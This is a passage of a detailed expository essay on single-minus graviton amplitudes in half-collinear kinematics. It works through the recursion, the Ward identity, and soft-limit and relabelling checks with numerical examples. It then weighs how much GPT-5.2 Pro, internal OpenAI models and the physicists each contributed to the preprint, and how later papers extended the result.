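The recursion starts from the three-graviton amplitude |[12]|, which is fixed by the ordinary symmetries of spacetime. Applying the identity once gives the four-graviton amplitude. If graviton 2 absorbs graviton 1, the remaining three have the amplitude |[34]|. Treating the other two cases the same way gives the short, symmetric formula quoted earlier, without the algebra needed to extract it from the step functions. The formula is correct for all half-collinear momenta, not just those in the outlier chamber.

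### Why the derivation needs a chamber

With more gravitons, the smaller amplitudes contain absolute values and step functions, so they change form at walls, where a bracket between gravitons or groups of gravitons changes sign. If one graviton absorbs another that has a large momentum, the shift can carry the smaller amplitude across a wall. To avoid this, Guevara and colleagues apply the identity only when ωₛ is very small. They then assume that the amplitude is analytic inside the outlier chamber, meaning that a single smooth formula describes it throughout. A formula that holds for small ωₛ then holds in the entire chamber.

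This assumption is less obvious than it sounds, because some of the possible walls run through the chamber. The direct calculation shows that these walls don't affect the amplitude, since V vanishes there. The symmetry argument therefore relies partly on the derivation it accompanies.

The preprint leaves open whether the symmetry can determine the amplitudes outside this region. In the earlier example, four outgoing gravitons each have ω = 1, with z̃ = 0, 1, 4 and 7, so two are above the average and two below. The amplitude is 516, but using the identity to remove the first graviton gives 448. The difficulty arises when the graviton at 7 absorbs the one at 0 and shifts to 3.5. This puts it below the graviton at 4, so their order has changed and the shift has crossed a wall.

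Another example has three outgoing gravitons with ω = 1 at z̃ = 1, 4 and 10, and a weak one with ω = 0.1 at z̃ = 7. The sum over trees gives 67.014, and removing the weak graviton with the identity gives the same value, so the identity can hold outside the outlier chamber. The missing step is a way to reach configurations in which no graviton is weak enough to remove without crossing a wall.

### The telescoping sum

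Inside the chamber, the proof is by induction. Substituting the product formula for n − 1 gravitons into the right-hand side of the identity gives the formula for n gravitons.

With the gravitons numbered as before and n − 1 as the outlier, let Sₐ be graviton a's factor in the product formula, so that M = S₁S₂⋯Sₙ₋₂. Removing graviton s, one of those below the average, eliminates its factor and removes the term |[as]| from each Sₐ with a < s.

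Suppose that a graviton i with a higher label absorbs s. Three things happen to the remaining factors:

- Those with a < s return to their full value Sₐ, because the bracket with i grows by exactly the term that was lost.
- Those with a between s and i fall to Sₐ − |[sa]|.
- The factor of i itself grows to Sᵢ + Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is the sum of |[sj]| over the outgoing gravitons j above i.

The outlier has no factor of its own, so only the first two changes apply when i is the outlier.

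The proof in the preprint depends on writing each of these terms as a difference. Define

Tᵢ = Rᵢ × (the product of Sₐ over a < s) × (the product of Sₐ − |[sa]| over s < a ≤ i) × (the product of Sₐ over a > i)

Since |[si]| = Rᵢ₋₁ − Rᵢ, the term in which i absorbs s simplifies to Tᵢ₋₁ − Tᵢ. Adding the terms cancels everything except the first piece, Tₛ, which is Rₛ times all the other factors. Since Rₛ = Sₛ, the sum is M.

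In the remaining terms, either a graviton with a lower label or the incoming one absorbs s. These terms telescope in the same way and also add up to M. The total is 2M, and the ½ in the identity reduces it to M, which completes the induction.

Because the two groups are equal, the ordinary 1/x part of the fractions in the original identity also drops out, leaving only the delta functions. The bracket [si] is negative throughout the first group and positive throughout the second, so the groups would cancel without the absolute values.

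A five-graviton example shows the cancellation. The four outgoing gravitons have ω = 1 and z̃ = 0, 1, 3 and 12. Their average z̃ is 4, so there is one outlier, and the product formula gives 16 × 13 × 9 = 1,872. If the first graviton is removed, the terms in which the second, third and fourth absorb it are 252, 756 and 864, which add up to 1,872. The term for the incoming graviton is 16 × 117, also 1,872.

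### Who made the additions

In the preprint, Guevara and colleagues write that GPT-5.2 Pro and an internal OpenAI model played a significant role "at all stages", but they don't break down the work. In the gluon paper, they had credited GPT-5.2 Pro with the conjecture and the internal model with the proof. For gravitons, the published conversation shows what GPT-5.2 Pro contributed up to the drafts, but nothing public shows what the internal model did.

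The symmetry derivation was part of the project by 4 March, when OpenAI described it in an announcement. OpenAI wrote that the amplitudes "were also found to be consistent with" the symmetry after further interaction with GPT-5.2 Pro. The model was therefore involved, but OpenAI did not say whether it proposed the identity, worked out the induction or only checked a physicist's calculation. According to an automatic summary of an interview about the project, carried on the site Summify, the model's draft was very close to the final paper, and the humans mainly verified it and added context such as the symmetry. A machine-made summary is weak evidence, and the two accounts are compatible if the physicists used the model while making the additions.

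The evidence more strongly suggests that the physicists chose the direction. Guevara co-authored the 2025 work that supplies the Ward identity, and he and Strominger had both helped to identify the symmetry in gravitational scattering in 2021. The gluon paper already described its results as expected to transform under Lw₁₊∞. The physicists also asked for a subleading soft theorem in the draft before the symmetry appeared in any of the model's published replies.

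None of this shows who carried out the steps. Latent Space reports that the conversation took about a day and the verification three weeks, which is roughly the whole interval between the two preprints. OpenAI has released no transcript from those weeks. The telescoping proof, the explicit general solution and the short four-graviton formula could each have come from a physicist, from GPT-5.2 Pro or from the internal model. A physicist could have corrected the prefactor by counting powers, or a model could have done so when asked to check the draft.

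## How the formulas were checked

GPT-5.2 Pro made the first checks itself. In its sixth reply, after working out the amplitudes for four and five gravitons, it tested them against the leading soft theorem from the physicist's second prompt. In that prompt, the multiplier for a soft graviton 1 is the sum of |[1i]| over all the other gravitons, but the model found half that sum.

### The factor of one half

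For four gravitons, the transcript that OpenAI published has the full calculation. If graviton 1 is soft, [12] and [13] are both small, so the one tree that contains both links drops out. The other two trees contain the link between 2 and 3, whose signs match. Together they give

½ |[23]| ( |[12]| + |[13]| + |[1, 2+3]| )

By momentum conservation the last bracket is |[14]|, and |[23]| is the three-graviton amplitude M₂₃₄. The multiplier is therefore ½(|[12]| + |[13]| + |[14]|).

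The model didn't explain where the ½ comes from, but it can be derived from the trees. A soft graviton contributes at leading order only if it is attached to the tree by a single link, say to graviton j. The step function on that link compares [1j] with the bracket between graviton 1 and all the other gravitons in the tree, which equals −[1n]. For V̄, the link counts only if [1j] and [1n] have opposite signs. By momentum conservation, the positive and negative brackets of graviton 1 have totals of equal size, so the links that count contribute exactly half of the sum in the physicist's version.

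The model's early guess satisfied the physicist's version of the theorem because the guess has no step functions and so produces no factor of ½. As written, it would have failed the corrected theorem, which includes the ½, although rescaling each amplitude by a suitable power of two would have fixed it. The gluon paper, which the physicist had pasted into the first prompt, also has a ½ in its soft theorem, and the model pointed out the similarity when it made the correction.

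It also told the physicist that multiplying all the amplitudes by 2 would remove the ½. This is wrong, because the theorem has an amplitude on each side and the two factors of 2 cancel. Removing the ½ would require multiplying the n-graviton amplitude by 2ⁿ⁻³, so that each additional graviton brings another factor of 2. The physicist kept the ½ and asked for it in the draft paper. In the preprint, it appears in the soft factors and the Ward identity.

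In the earlier four-graviton example, the theorem predicts ½(1 + 5 + 6) × 4 = 24 for graviton 1, which is the exact amplitude even though that graviton isn't soft. Without the ½, it would predict 48. For graviton 2, it predicts ½(1 + 4 + 3) × 5 = 20, which is too low because ω₂ = 1 is not small. If the other outgoing gravitons stay the same, the ratio of the amplitude to the prediction is 1 + ω₂/5, which falls from 1.2 at ω₂ = 1 to 1.02 at ω₂ = 0.1 and 1.002 at ω₂ = 0.01.

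### Five gravitons

The model reported that it had run a numerical test of this kind for five gravitons, evaluating the recursion for generic momenta and scaling down graviton 1, and that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The printout contains no momenta, values or code, so outsiders can't repeat the test or confirm that it took place.

The accompanying algebra is only a sketch. The model listed the terms that it thought mattered and then stated the result after the words "Carrying that bookkeeping through". The result is right, but some of the bookkeeping is not. Recall that the five-graviton amplitude is

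M₁₂₃₄₅ = V̄₁₂₃₄ − V₁₂₃₄ − |[15]| V₂₃₄ − |[25]| V₁₃₄ − |[35]| V₁₂₄ − |[45]| V₁₂₃

Let S be half the sum of |[12]|, |[13]|, |[14]| and |[15]|. By the argument above, V̄₁₂₃₄ tends to S V̄₂₃₄ when graviton 1 is soft. V uses the other half of the brackets, the ones with the same sign as [15]. That half includes [15] itself, but graviton 5 is not in the trees, so V₁₂₃₄ tends to (S − |[15]|) V₂₃₄. The first two terms of the amplitude then give

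S (V̄₂₃₄ − V₂₃₄) + |[15]| V₂₃₄

and the third term cancels the surplus. What remains is S M₂₃₄₅, as the theorem requires. The last three terms shrink as the square of the soft energy and play no part.

The model had described the third term as the contribution from attaching the soft graviton to graviton 5, but that term actually cancels a surplus. It also wrote that the last three terms were needed at leading order. The physicist did not comment on any of this in the published conversation.

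The model did not test its final product formula in that conversation. In its ninth reply, it wrote the formula out for four, five and six gravitons but did not compare any of these with the recursion or a soft limit. However, the leading soft theorem is easy to see in the product. If one of the gravitons below the average becomes soft, its own factor supplies the multiplier, and each of the other factors loses at most one small bracket.

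Within the outlier chamber, the theorem provides no check for the other two gravitons, the incoming one and the outlier. The incoming graviton balances the momentum of all the rest, so it cannot become soft on its own. If the outlier becomes soft with its z̃ fixed, the average falls below the highest of the remaining z̃'s and the momenta leave the chamber.

### The physicists' three weeks

OpenAI said in its March announcement, which Lupsasca wrote, that the final formulas "were verified analytically and checked for consistency with known physical limits". It did not name the limits, though the soft limit is presumably one of them. It also said that much of the time since the gluon result went into confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing up the results, and comparatively little into generating conjectures.

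Latent Space reports that generating the results took less than three days and verifying them took three weeks. OpenAI's two announcements were only 19 days apart, so the three-week figure may be approximate, or the checking may have begun before the gluon paper came out.

The same work took about a week for the gluon paper, according to the Harvard Gazette. It would make sense for gravity to take longer, because the gluon formula could be compared with the amplitudes Guevara had computed by hand, but nobody seems to have had a similar list for gravitons. Only the three-graviton amplitude was well known.

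Gravity also has fewer consistency conditions to check, because symmetry under relabelling the gravitons replaces all the colour relations that Guevara and colleagues checked for gluons.

In the graviton preprint, Guevara and colleagues do not list their checks. They state that the symmetry under relabelling holds and that the recursion does not make it obvious, but they show no calculation beyond four gravitons. The model's drafts had a subsection on consistency requirements, including both soft theorems. The preprint lacks this subsection and introduces the soft theorems through the Ward identity.

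It is also unclear who checked which step, and whether the models did some of the checking. In the published conversation, the physicist asks for a verification only once, in the prompt about the LSZ reduction. Neither the preprint nor the announcement mentions any code or a computer-checked proof, so anyone testing the formulas has to work from the equations.

### Four gravitons from three diagrams

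That is not hard for four gravitons. One can get the amplitude directly from the recursion, without spanning trees or the master identity. The recursion has three terms, one for each way of pairing two of the positive-helicity gravitons:

p₄² F₁₂₃ = [14]² [23]² / ((p₂ + p₃)² + iε)
 + [24]² [13]² / ((p₁ + p₃)² + iε)
 + [34]² [12]² / ((p₁ + p₂)² + iε)

Here momentum conservation has turned [1, 2+3]² into [14]², and similarly for the others. The ordinary 1/x parts of the three fractions cancel when p₄² = 0, which is the textbook result. The delta functions remain. With the preprint's normalisation, in which a delta function integrates to 2π, the first term contributes

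−(i/2) [14]² |[23]| δ(⟨23⟩)

The condition p₄² = 0 comes with a delta function of its own. If ⟨23⟩ = 0, then p₄² is just ⟨12⟩[1, 2+3], so

δ(p₄²) = δ(⟨12⟩) / |[14]|

This cancels one of the two powers of [14]. Apart from factors of i, which the definition of the stripped amplitude absorbs, the first term reduces to ½ |[14]| |[23]|. The other two terms simplify in the same way, and the three add up to the short, symmetric formula for M₁₂₃₄ quoted earlier. Guevara and colleagues derive that formula by manipulating step functions, so reaching it by a much shorter route is reassuring.

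In the example, the formula gives ½(9 + 15 + 24) = 24, the product of soft factors gives 6 × 4 = 24, and the Ward identity, which adds one graviton at a time, gives ½(1 × 9 + 5 × 3 + 6 × 4) = 24. These three calculations compare only two different sums. For four gravitons, the Ward identity has the same three terms as the general formula, so the arithmetic is identical even though the derivations differ. The product 6 × 4 is a factorised form of the second sum, the sum over trees, 20 + 4.

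Even so, that comparison would catch several mistakes. Leaving the ½ out of the Ward identity gives 48, leaving the step functions out of the tree sum gives 29, and the model's original guess gives 1,278.

But V is zero in this example, so an error in V would go unnoticed. The earlier example with two incoming gravitons, where the trees and the short formula both give 9, does test V. Neither example tests the weights M̄, which correct for groups of three or more gravitons and first matter when there are five gravitons.

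### A test with five gravitons

The symmetry under relabelling tests the weights. The recursion leaves one graviton out of the trees, normally the incoming one with negative helicity. If the stripped amplitude is symmetric, leaving out any other graviton must give the same number, even though the calculation looks different.

In the earlier five-graviton example outside the outlier chamber, gravitons 1 to 4 are outgoing with ω = 1 and z̃ = 0, 1, 4 and 7, and graviton 5 is incoming with ω = −4 and z̃ = 3. With graviton 5 left out, V and all the weights for larger groups vanish, and the eight surviving trees add up to 516.

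Now leave out graviton 4 instead. The trees then join gravitons 1, 2, 3 and 5, which include both incoming and outgoing particles, and V no longer vanishes. The recursion becomes

M = V̄₁₂₃₅ − V₁₂₃₅ − |[14]| V₂₃₅ − |[24]| V₁₃₅ − |[34]| V₁₂₅ − |[45]| V₁₂₃

Working through the trees gives V̄₁₂₃₅ = 756 and V₁₂₃₅ = 60. Of the smaller vertices, V₂₃₅ = 12 and V₁₃₅ = 16, while the other two are zero. The amplitude is

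756 − 60 − 7 × 12 − 6 × 16 = 516

Without the weights M̄, the result would have been 696. The test uses every part of the recursion, and the two calculations have little in common, but one set of momenta cannot prove the symmetry. The test also covers momenta for which neither the product formula nor the preprint's symmetry derivation is available.

### What the two derivations share

The strongest check for any number of gravitons in the outlier chamber is that the recursion and the Lw₁₊∞ Ward identity lead to the same product formula. The two would disagree if the argument about increasing trees had discarded a tree that should have counted. The ½ also arises differently in each derivation. It appears in the tree calculation because half of the brackets have the right sign, and it comes from the delta-function part of 1/(x + iε) in the Ward identity.

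The symmetry derivation is weaker evidence than the recursion, however. The recursion is equivalent to summing Feynman diagrams, while the symmetry derivation covers only the outlier chamber and its reorderings, and depends on assumptions about the Ward identity and the smoothness of the amplitude. Because the product formula already had a proof, the two derivations' agreement is probably better evidence for the assumed identity than for the formula. The team may have first used the symmetry as a check, since OpenAI describes the amplitudes only as consistent with it.

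All of these tests cover only the stripped amplitude in the special frame, where the prefactor equals 1, so they could not have revealed the wrong prefactor in the model's drafts.

They also all use the Feynman prescription, in which each propagator is 1/(p² + iε). This matters more here than in most amplitude calculations because the result consists entirely of delta-function terms that the iε produces. With only the principal value of each propagator, the three diagrams above would cancel and the four-graviton amplitude would be zero. The Feynman prescription is the standard choice, but the gluon paper notes that physicists have considered others in Klein signature. Comparing the formulas cannot show which prescription is appropriate there.

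## How other physicists have used and judged the result

Within weeks of the graviton preprint, Brandhuber and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London extended both the gluon and the graviton amplitudes to supersymmetric theories. In these theories, each gluon or graviton belongs to a family of particles with different spins, and supersymmetry relates their amplitudes. The group worked mainly on N=4 super Yang–Mills theory, a version of Yang–Mills theory with four supersymmetries that theorists use to test ideas. In the special frame, the half-collinear amplitudes for gluons and their partners all share one stripped amplitude.

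Brandhuber and colleagues' main result is that these half-collinear amplitudes have dual superconformal symmetry, a hidden symmetry of the theory's ordinary tree amplitudes. The usual proof relies on the BCFW recursion, which shifts the momenta by a variable amount and uses the isolated values of that amount at which a propagator becomes infinite. When every angle bracket is zero, there are no such values, so the recursion misses the half-collinear amplitudes. The researchers therefore had to prove the symmetry directly.

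They also wrote down the version for N=8 supergravity. For five or more gravitons they refer the reader to the stripped amplitudes in the preprint, so this is not an independent test of the formulas. They did rework the prefactor. Their stripped amplitude has weight 2(n − 2) in the reference spinor r, which agrees with the count made earlier but not with the preprint's footnote. They also note that the preprint's stripped amplitude is not strictly free of helicity weight, because the preprint's prefactor contains ⟨ra⟩³. This factor changes sign when the signs of both λ and λ̃ are reversed for one graviton, but that reversal leaves the graviton's momentum unchanged and should leave the amplitude unchanged too. The new prefactor contains only even powers and absolute values. Neither point affects the results in the special frame.

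They write that symmetry under relabelling and the correct scaling fix the three- and four-graviton amplitudes up to an overall factor, which would be a real check if it held. For four gravitons this seems too strong, since the sum of the squares of all six brackets has the same symmetry and scaling. In the earlier example, this sum is 168, while the amplitude is 24. Another condition, such as the soft theorem, is needed to exclude the sum.

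### Counting strings instead of summing diagrams

In a more demanding comparison in August, Guevara, Lupsasca, Strominger and Juan Maldacena of the Institute for Advanced Study recovered the product formula from a different theory, the BFSS model (*Single-Minus Graviton Amplitudes from Matrix Theory*, 2026). The model is named after Banks, Fischler, Shenker and Susskind, who conjectured in the 1990s that the quantum mechanics of very large matrices is equivalent to M-theory, an eleven-dimensional theory that contains gravity.

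A direct test of the conjecture is to compute a graviton amplitude from the matrix model and compare it with the gravitational answer. This is usually too hard, but it becomes feasible when all the gravitons preserve a common supersymmetry, which requires the dot product of every pair of momenta to vanish. Three massless particles always satisfy this condition, and Herderschee and Maldacena had already derived the three-graviton amplitude from the matrix model. Half-collinear momenta satisfy it for any number of gravitons.

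The calculation begins by curling two of the directions into circles. Momentum around a circle comes in whole units, so each graviton has a pair of integers (N, n) in place of ω and ωz̃. The square bracket of gravitons i and j becomes, up to a fixed factor, the integer Nᵢnⱼ − Nⱼnᵢ. Each graviton corresponds to a string that carries the two integers as charges. The strings join into a web whose outer ends sit on D3-branes.

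In this picture the stripped amplitude is an index, a count of the web's bound states in which some states count negatively. As the branes move, the index changes only when the web can break in two. A formula from earlier work by Ashoke Sen and others gives the size of the jump. In the outlier chamber one can detach the strings in sequence, and each step multiplies the index by a single integer.

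Take three outgoing gravitons with charges (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 6). Detaching the second string from the third gives a factor of 6 − 1 = 5. Those two then act as one string with charges (2, 7), and detaching the first string gives a factor of 7. The index is 35, and the product formula gives (1 + 6) × 5 = 35. (This is the earlier four-graviton example with the highest z̃ moved from 5 to 6. With 5, the combined string would have charges (2, 6), and the simple version of Sen's method requires charges without a common factor.)

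The same technique produces the Lw₁₊∞ Ward identity, which the March preprint assumed. The derivation starts with the string of a very weak graviton s far from the web, where the index is zero, and moves it towards the centre. The string crosses every string j with positive [sj], and each crossing adds |[sj]| times the index of the web in which j has absorbed s. From the other side, it crosses the strings with negative [sj] instead. Both routes end at the same web, so each sum equals the full amplitude, and their average has the factor of ½ in the identity.

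This argument works in any chamber if s is weak enough. It fits the earlier example with two outgoing gravitons above the average, where the identity gave the right answer for a weak graviton.

In the August paper, Guevara and colleagues compared the product itself with the index only in the outlier chamber, and they assumed that Sen's rules also hold in the field theory they needed. Their method is independent of the original calculation, but three of the four authors also wrote the March preprint.

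They also worked out a case that needs only ordinary gravity, in which all the gravitons except one incoming and one outgoing have momentum in the same direction. The gravitons that share a direction form a plane wave, and the amplitude describes one graviton travelling through it. Each graviton in the wave acts on the travelling graviton once, at any time along its path, and integrating over that time gives a delta function. This is perhaps the easiest way to see where the extra delta functions come from. The coefficient agrees with the product formula at the edge of the outlier chamber, where each factor reduces to one bracket.

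### Gluons as knots

In October, Guevara (2026) interpreted the gluon amplitudes geometrically in *Gluons and Knots*. He draws each gluon's λ̃ as an arrow in a plane and places the arrows head to tail in colour order. Because momentum is conserved, the arrows form a closed polygon, which may cross itself. The stripped amplitude is an integer that depends only on the polygon's shape. When a corner passes through a distant edge, the polygon splits into two smaller ones, and the integer jumps by the product of their amplitudes.

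Guevara then turned the polygon into a knot by choosing which strand passes over the other at each crossing. The amplitude becomes a sum of coefficients from a standard knot polynomial. Its magnitude is 2 for a five-pointed star and 5 for the sharpest seven-pointed star, so the values outside the decay kinematics are not limited to 1, −1 and 0. The February paper's five-gluon expression confirms the value of 2, because all eight of its terms have the same sign for a five-pointed star.

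The work also refines the February formula by showing that many of its walls are spurious, meaning that individual terms jump there but the total does not. The August paper describes a similar restriction for gravitons. The polynomial can change only where the bracket between one graviton and a group of others vanishes, a shorter list of places than the one in the March preprint.

Other physicists have so far mostly cited the graviton result. Guevara lists a 2026 paper by Serrani and Skvortsov on self-dual and higher-spin theories as a further extension to gravitons. *Topics in Celestial holography* (2026), a review of attempts to describe scattering using a theory on the boundary of spacetime, mentions both sets of amplitudes as examples of those that soft limits or Ward identities can constrain.

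OpenAI wrote in February that the gluon preprint was being submitted for publication. It did not mention a submission for the graviton preprint in its March announcement. In October, Guevara cited both as preprints but gave journal references for older papers, so probably neither had appeared in a journal by then.

### How much physicists already knew

The February paper acknowledges two precedents: the long-known three-gluon amplitude and Witten's 2004 work on twistor space. In Witten's work, a tree amplitude with q negative-helicity gluons corresponds to curves of degree q − 1. For q = 1 the curve shrinks to a point, which means that every ⟨ij⟩ vanishes, as Brandhuber and colleagues explain.

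Specialists therefore had good reason to know where any nonzero single-minus gluon amplitude would have to occur, two decades before anyone published its value for general n. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) describes the gluon paper as confirming a conjecture. On this reading, textbooks habitually repeated the claim that the amplitudes vanish, but not everyone in the field believed it. OpenAI's phrase in March, "long assumed to vanish", therefore somewhat overstates the reversal, although the formulas themselves were new.

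Part of the graviton derivation also had precedents. In its third reply, GPT-5.2 Pro solved the recursion for generic momenta with a sum over spanning trees, a solution Miller traces through several earlier papers. Bern, Dixon, Perelstein and Rozowsky had equivalent expressions, Nguyen, Spradlin, Volovich and Wen found the trees independently in amplitudes with two negative helicities, and Krasnov, Scarinci and Delfino showed how the formula follows from the recursion. The physicist's prompt did not include the solution, so the model either recalled it or worked it out again. Human authors also rediscover known results, and Miller mentions having done so accidentally with a related formula. The precedents do not cover the step functions that appear when the momenta are half-collinear, or the product formula.

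### Does it matter for gravity?

Miller points out that no real graviton in ordinary spacetime can have these momenta. Even in Klein signature, they are a vanishingly small part of all possible momenta. Brandhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the amplitudes therefore do not contribute to cross sections, the quantities that collider experiments measure.

They reply that three-particle amplitudes have the same defect and are nonetheless the starting point of the BCFW recursion, which builds all the other tree amplitudes. They add that any account of the symmetries of scattering is incomplete without the half-collinear part. The second argument seems better to me. Three-particle amplitudes are accepted because they are useful for computing other things. Nobody has yet shown that the larger single-minus amplitudes are useful in that way, and the standard recursion cannot detect them.

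In the March preprint, Guevara and colleagues base their case on self-dual gravity. They write that a complete solution of the quantum theory is "conceivably within reach" and may shed light on quantum Einstein gravity. According to Miller's notes on the same theory, however, self-dual gravity is not unitary, meaning that the probabilities of all possible outcomes do not always add up to one. A realistic theory must be unitary, so lessons from self-dual gravity may not apply to it.

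Miller also leaves the standard account of the theory largely in place. The abstract still describes one-loop amplitudes whose helicities are all positive as the only nontrivial ones, and the half-collinear amplitudes appear in a footnote and a short passage on the loophole. Miller is familiar with the work, having written with Guevara, and has another joint paper in preparation. The treatment may reflect that most uses of the theory involve generic momenta.

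A connection between the new tree amplitudes and the one-loop amplitudes would strengthen the case that the new ones are important. Brandhuber and colleagues ask whether the half-collinear trees in self-dual Yang–Mills theory leave an imprint on the known one-loop results, which they call a natural first question but do not answer.

OpenAI called the graviton result "a small step" towards reconciling quantum mechanics with general relativity, which assumes that the result leads in that direction. The August paper is the best evidence so far of the result's value, because it put the amplitudes to use. Theorists who want to test the BFSS conjecture now have a target for every number of gravitons. But the test also requires half-collinear momenta, so it brings the amplitudes no closer to an experiment.

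### Who should get the credit?

Both outside physicists OpenAI quoted were commenting on the gluon paper. Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, called it "journal-level research advancing the frontiers of theoretical physics" and saw the pairing of GPT-5.2 with human experts as a template for validating what language models propose. Nima Arkani-Hamed focused his praise on finding simple formulas, which he said had always been fiddly and which he had long suspected computers could automate. He thought the gluon problem was especially well suited to current AI tools, and hoped for a general-purpose tool that recognises simple formulas.

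Neither statement can be taken as a judgment of the graviton work, which appeared three weeks later and gave the model a different task. GPT-5.2 Pro had simplified gluon expressions that the human authors had worked out by hand, but for gravitons it had no such expressions and had to derive the general solution from a recursion. OpenAI quoted no outside physicist in its March announcement.

That announcement describes the gluon paper as an "anchor" that made the extension possible, so one could object that the model only filled in a template. That objection has some force, because the physicists had already written that the construction carries over to gravitons, and they supplied the recursion and a worked proof to imitate. Brandhuber and colleagues likewise obtained their supergravity formula by following "precisely the same logic" as in the gluon case.

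Much of theoretical physics consists of extending a known result to a neighbouring theory, and physicists call the outcome new if nobody had it before. By that standard the graviton formula is a discovery. The outlier chamber also has no counterpart in the gluon paper that served as a template. But because that template existed, the episode provides little evidence about whether a model could have chosen the problem or noticed the loophole unaided.

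Later papers describe their use of AI quite differently. Brandhuber and colleagues say they did most of their calculations with help from Claude Opus 4.6 Extended, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and that physicists supervised it and confirmed everything. In the August paper on matrix theory, Guevara and colleagues credit the human authors with the ideas, arguments and writing. An internal OpenAI model helped with parts of the analysis, numerical factors and copy editing.

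Guevara's October paper is the most specific about the models' role. An automated research system called Black-Box-Arena devised the structure of the knot formula, but the formula it produced was wrong. Guevara corrected it and supplied the interpretation. After the first version was finished, GPT-6 Astra found another proof. The March preprint gives much less detail. It has one sentence on the models' role and doesn't mention the model's mistakes, which readers can find only in the transcript.

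### OpenAI's three roles

OpenAI co-authored the result, owns the model and publicized both. Kevin Weil signed the preprints on its behalf, and Lupsasca, who works there, wrote both announcements. The other authors also have ties to the company. In the gluon paper, Strominger thanks OpenAI for its hospitality while the group finished the project. Both preprints list only Harvard as his affiliation, but by August he was affiliated with OpenAI as well. OpenAI also chose which outside opinions to publish. One came from Arkani-Hamed, who works at the same institute as Guevara and is thanked in the gluon paper for discussions.

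This matters mainly for claims about the model. OpenAI chose which conversation to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar problems its models failed to solve in the same period. A success rate would be better evidence of the model's ability than one success. All of this has little bearing on whether the formulas are right, since anyone can evaluate them, and the Queen Mary group could build on them without OpenAI's help.

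The transcript partly offsets this, since a company interested only in publicity would probably not have released the model's wrong formula and the incorrect derivation behind it. The claim about speed has less support. OpenAI wrote that the extension would have taken human authors "considerable time", but the announcement gives no figure, and the authors best placed to estimate that time had just worked out the gluon case themselves.
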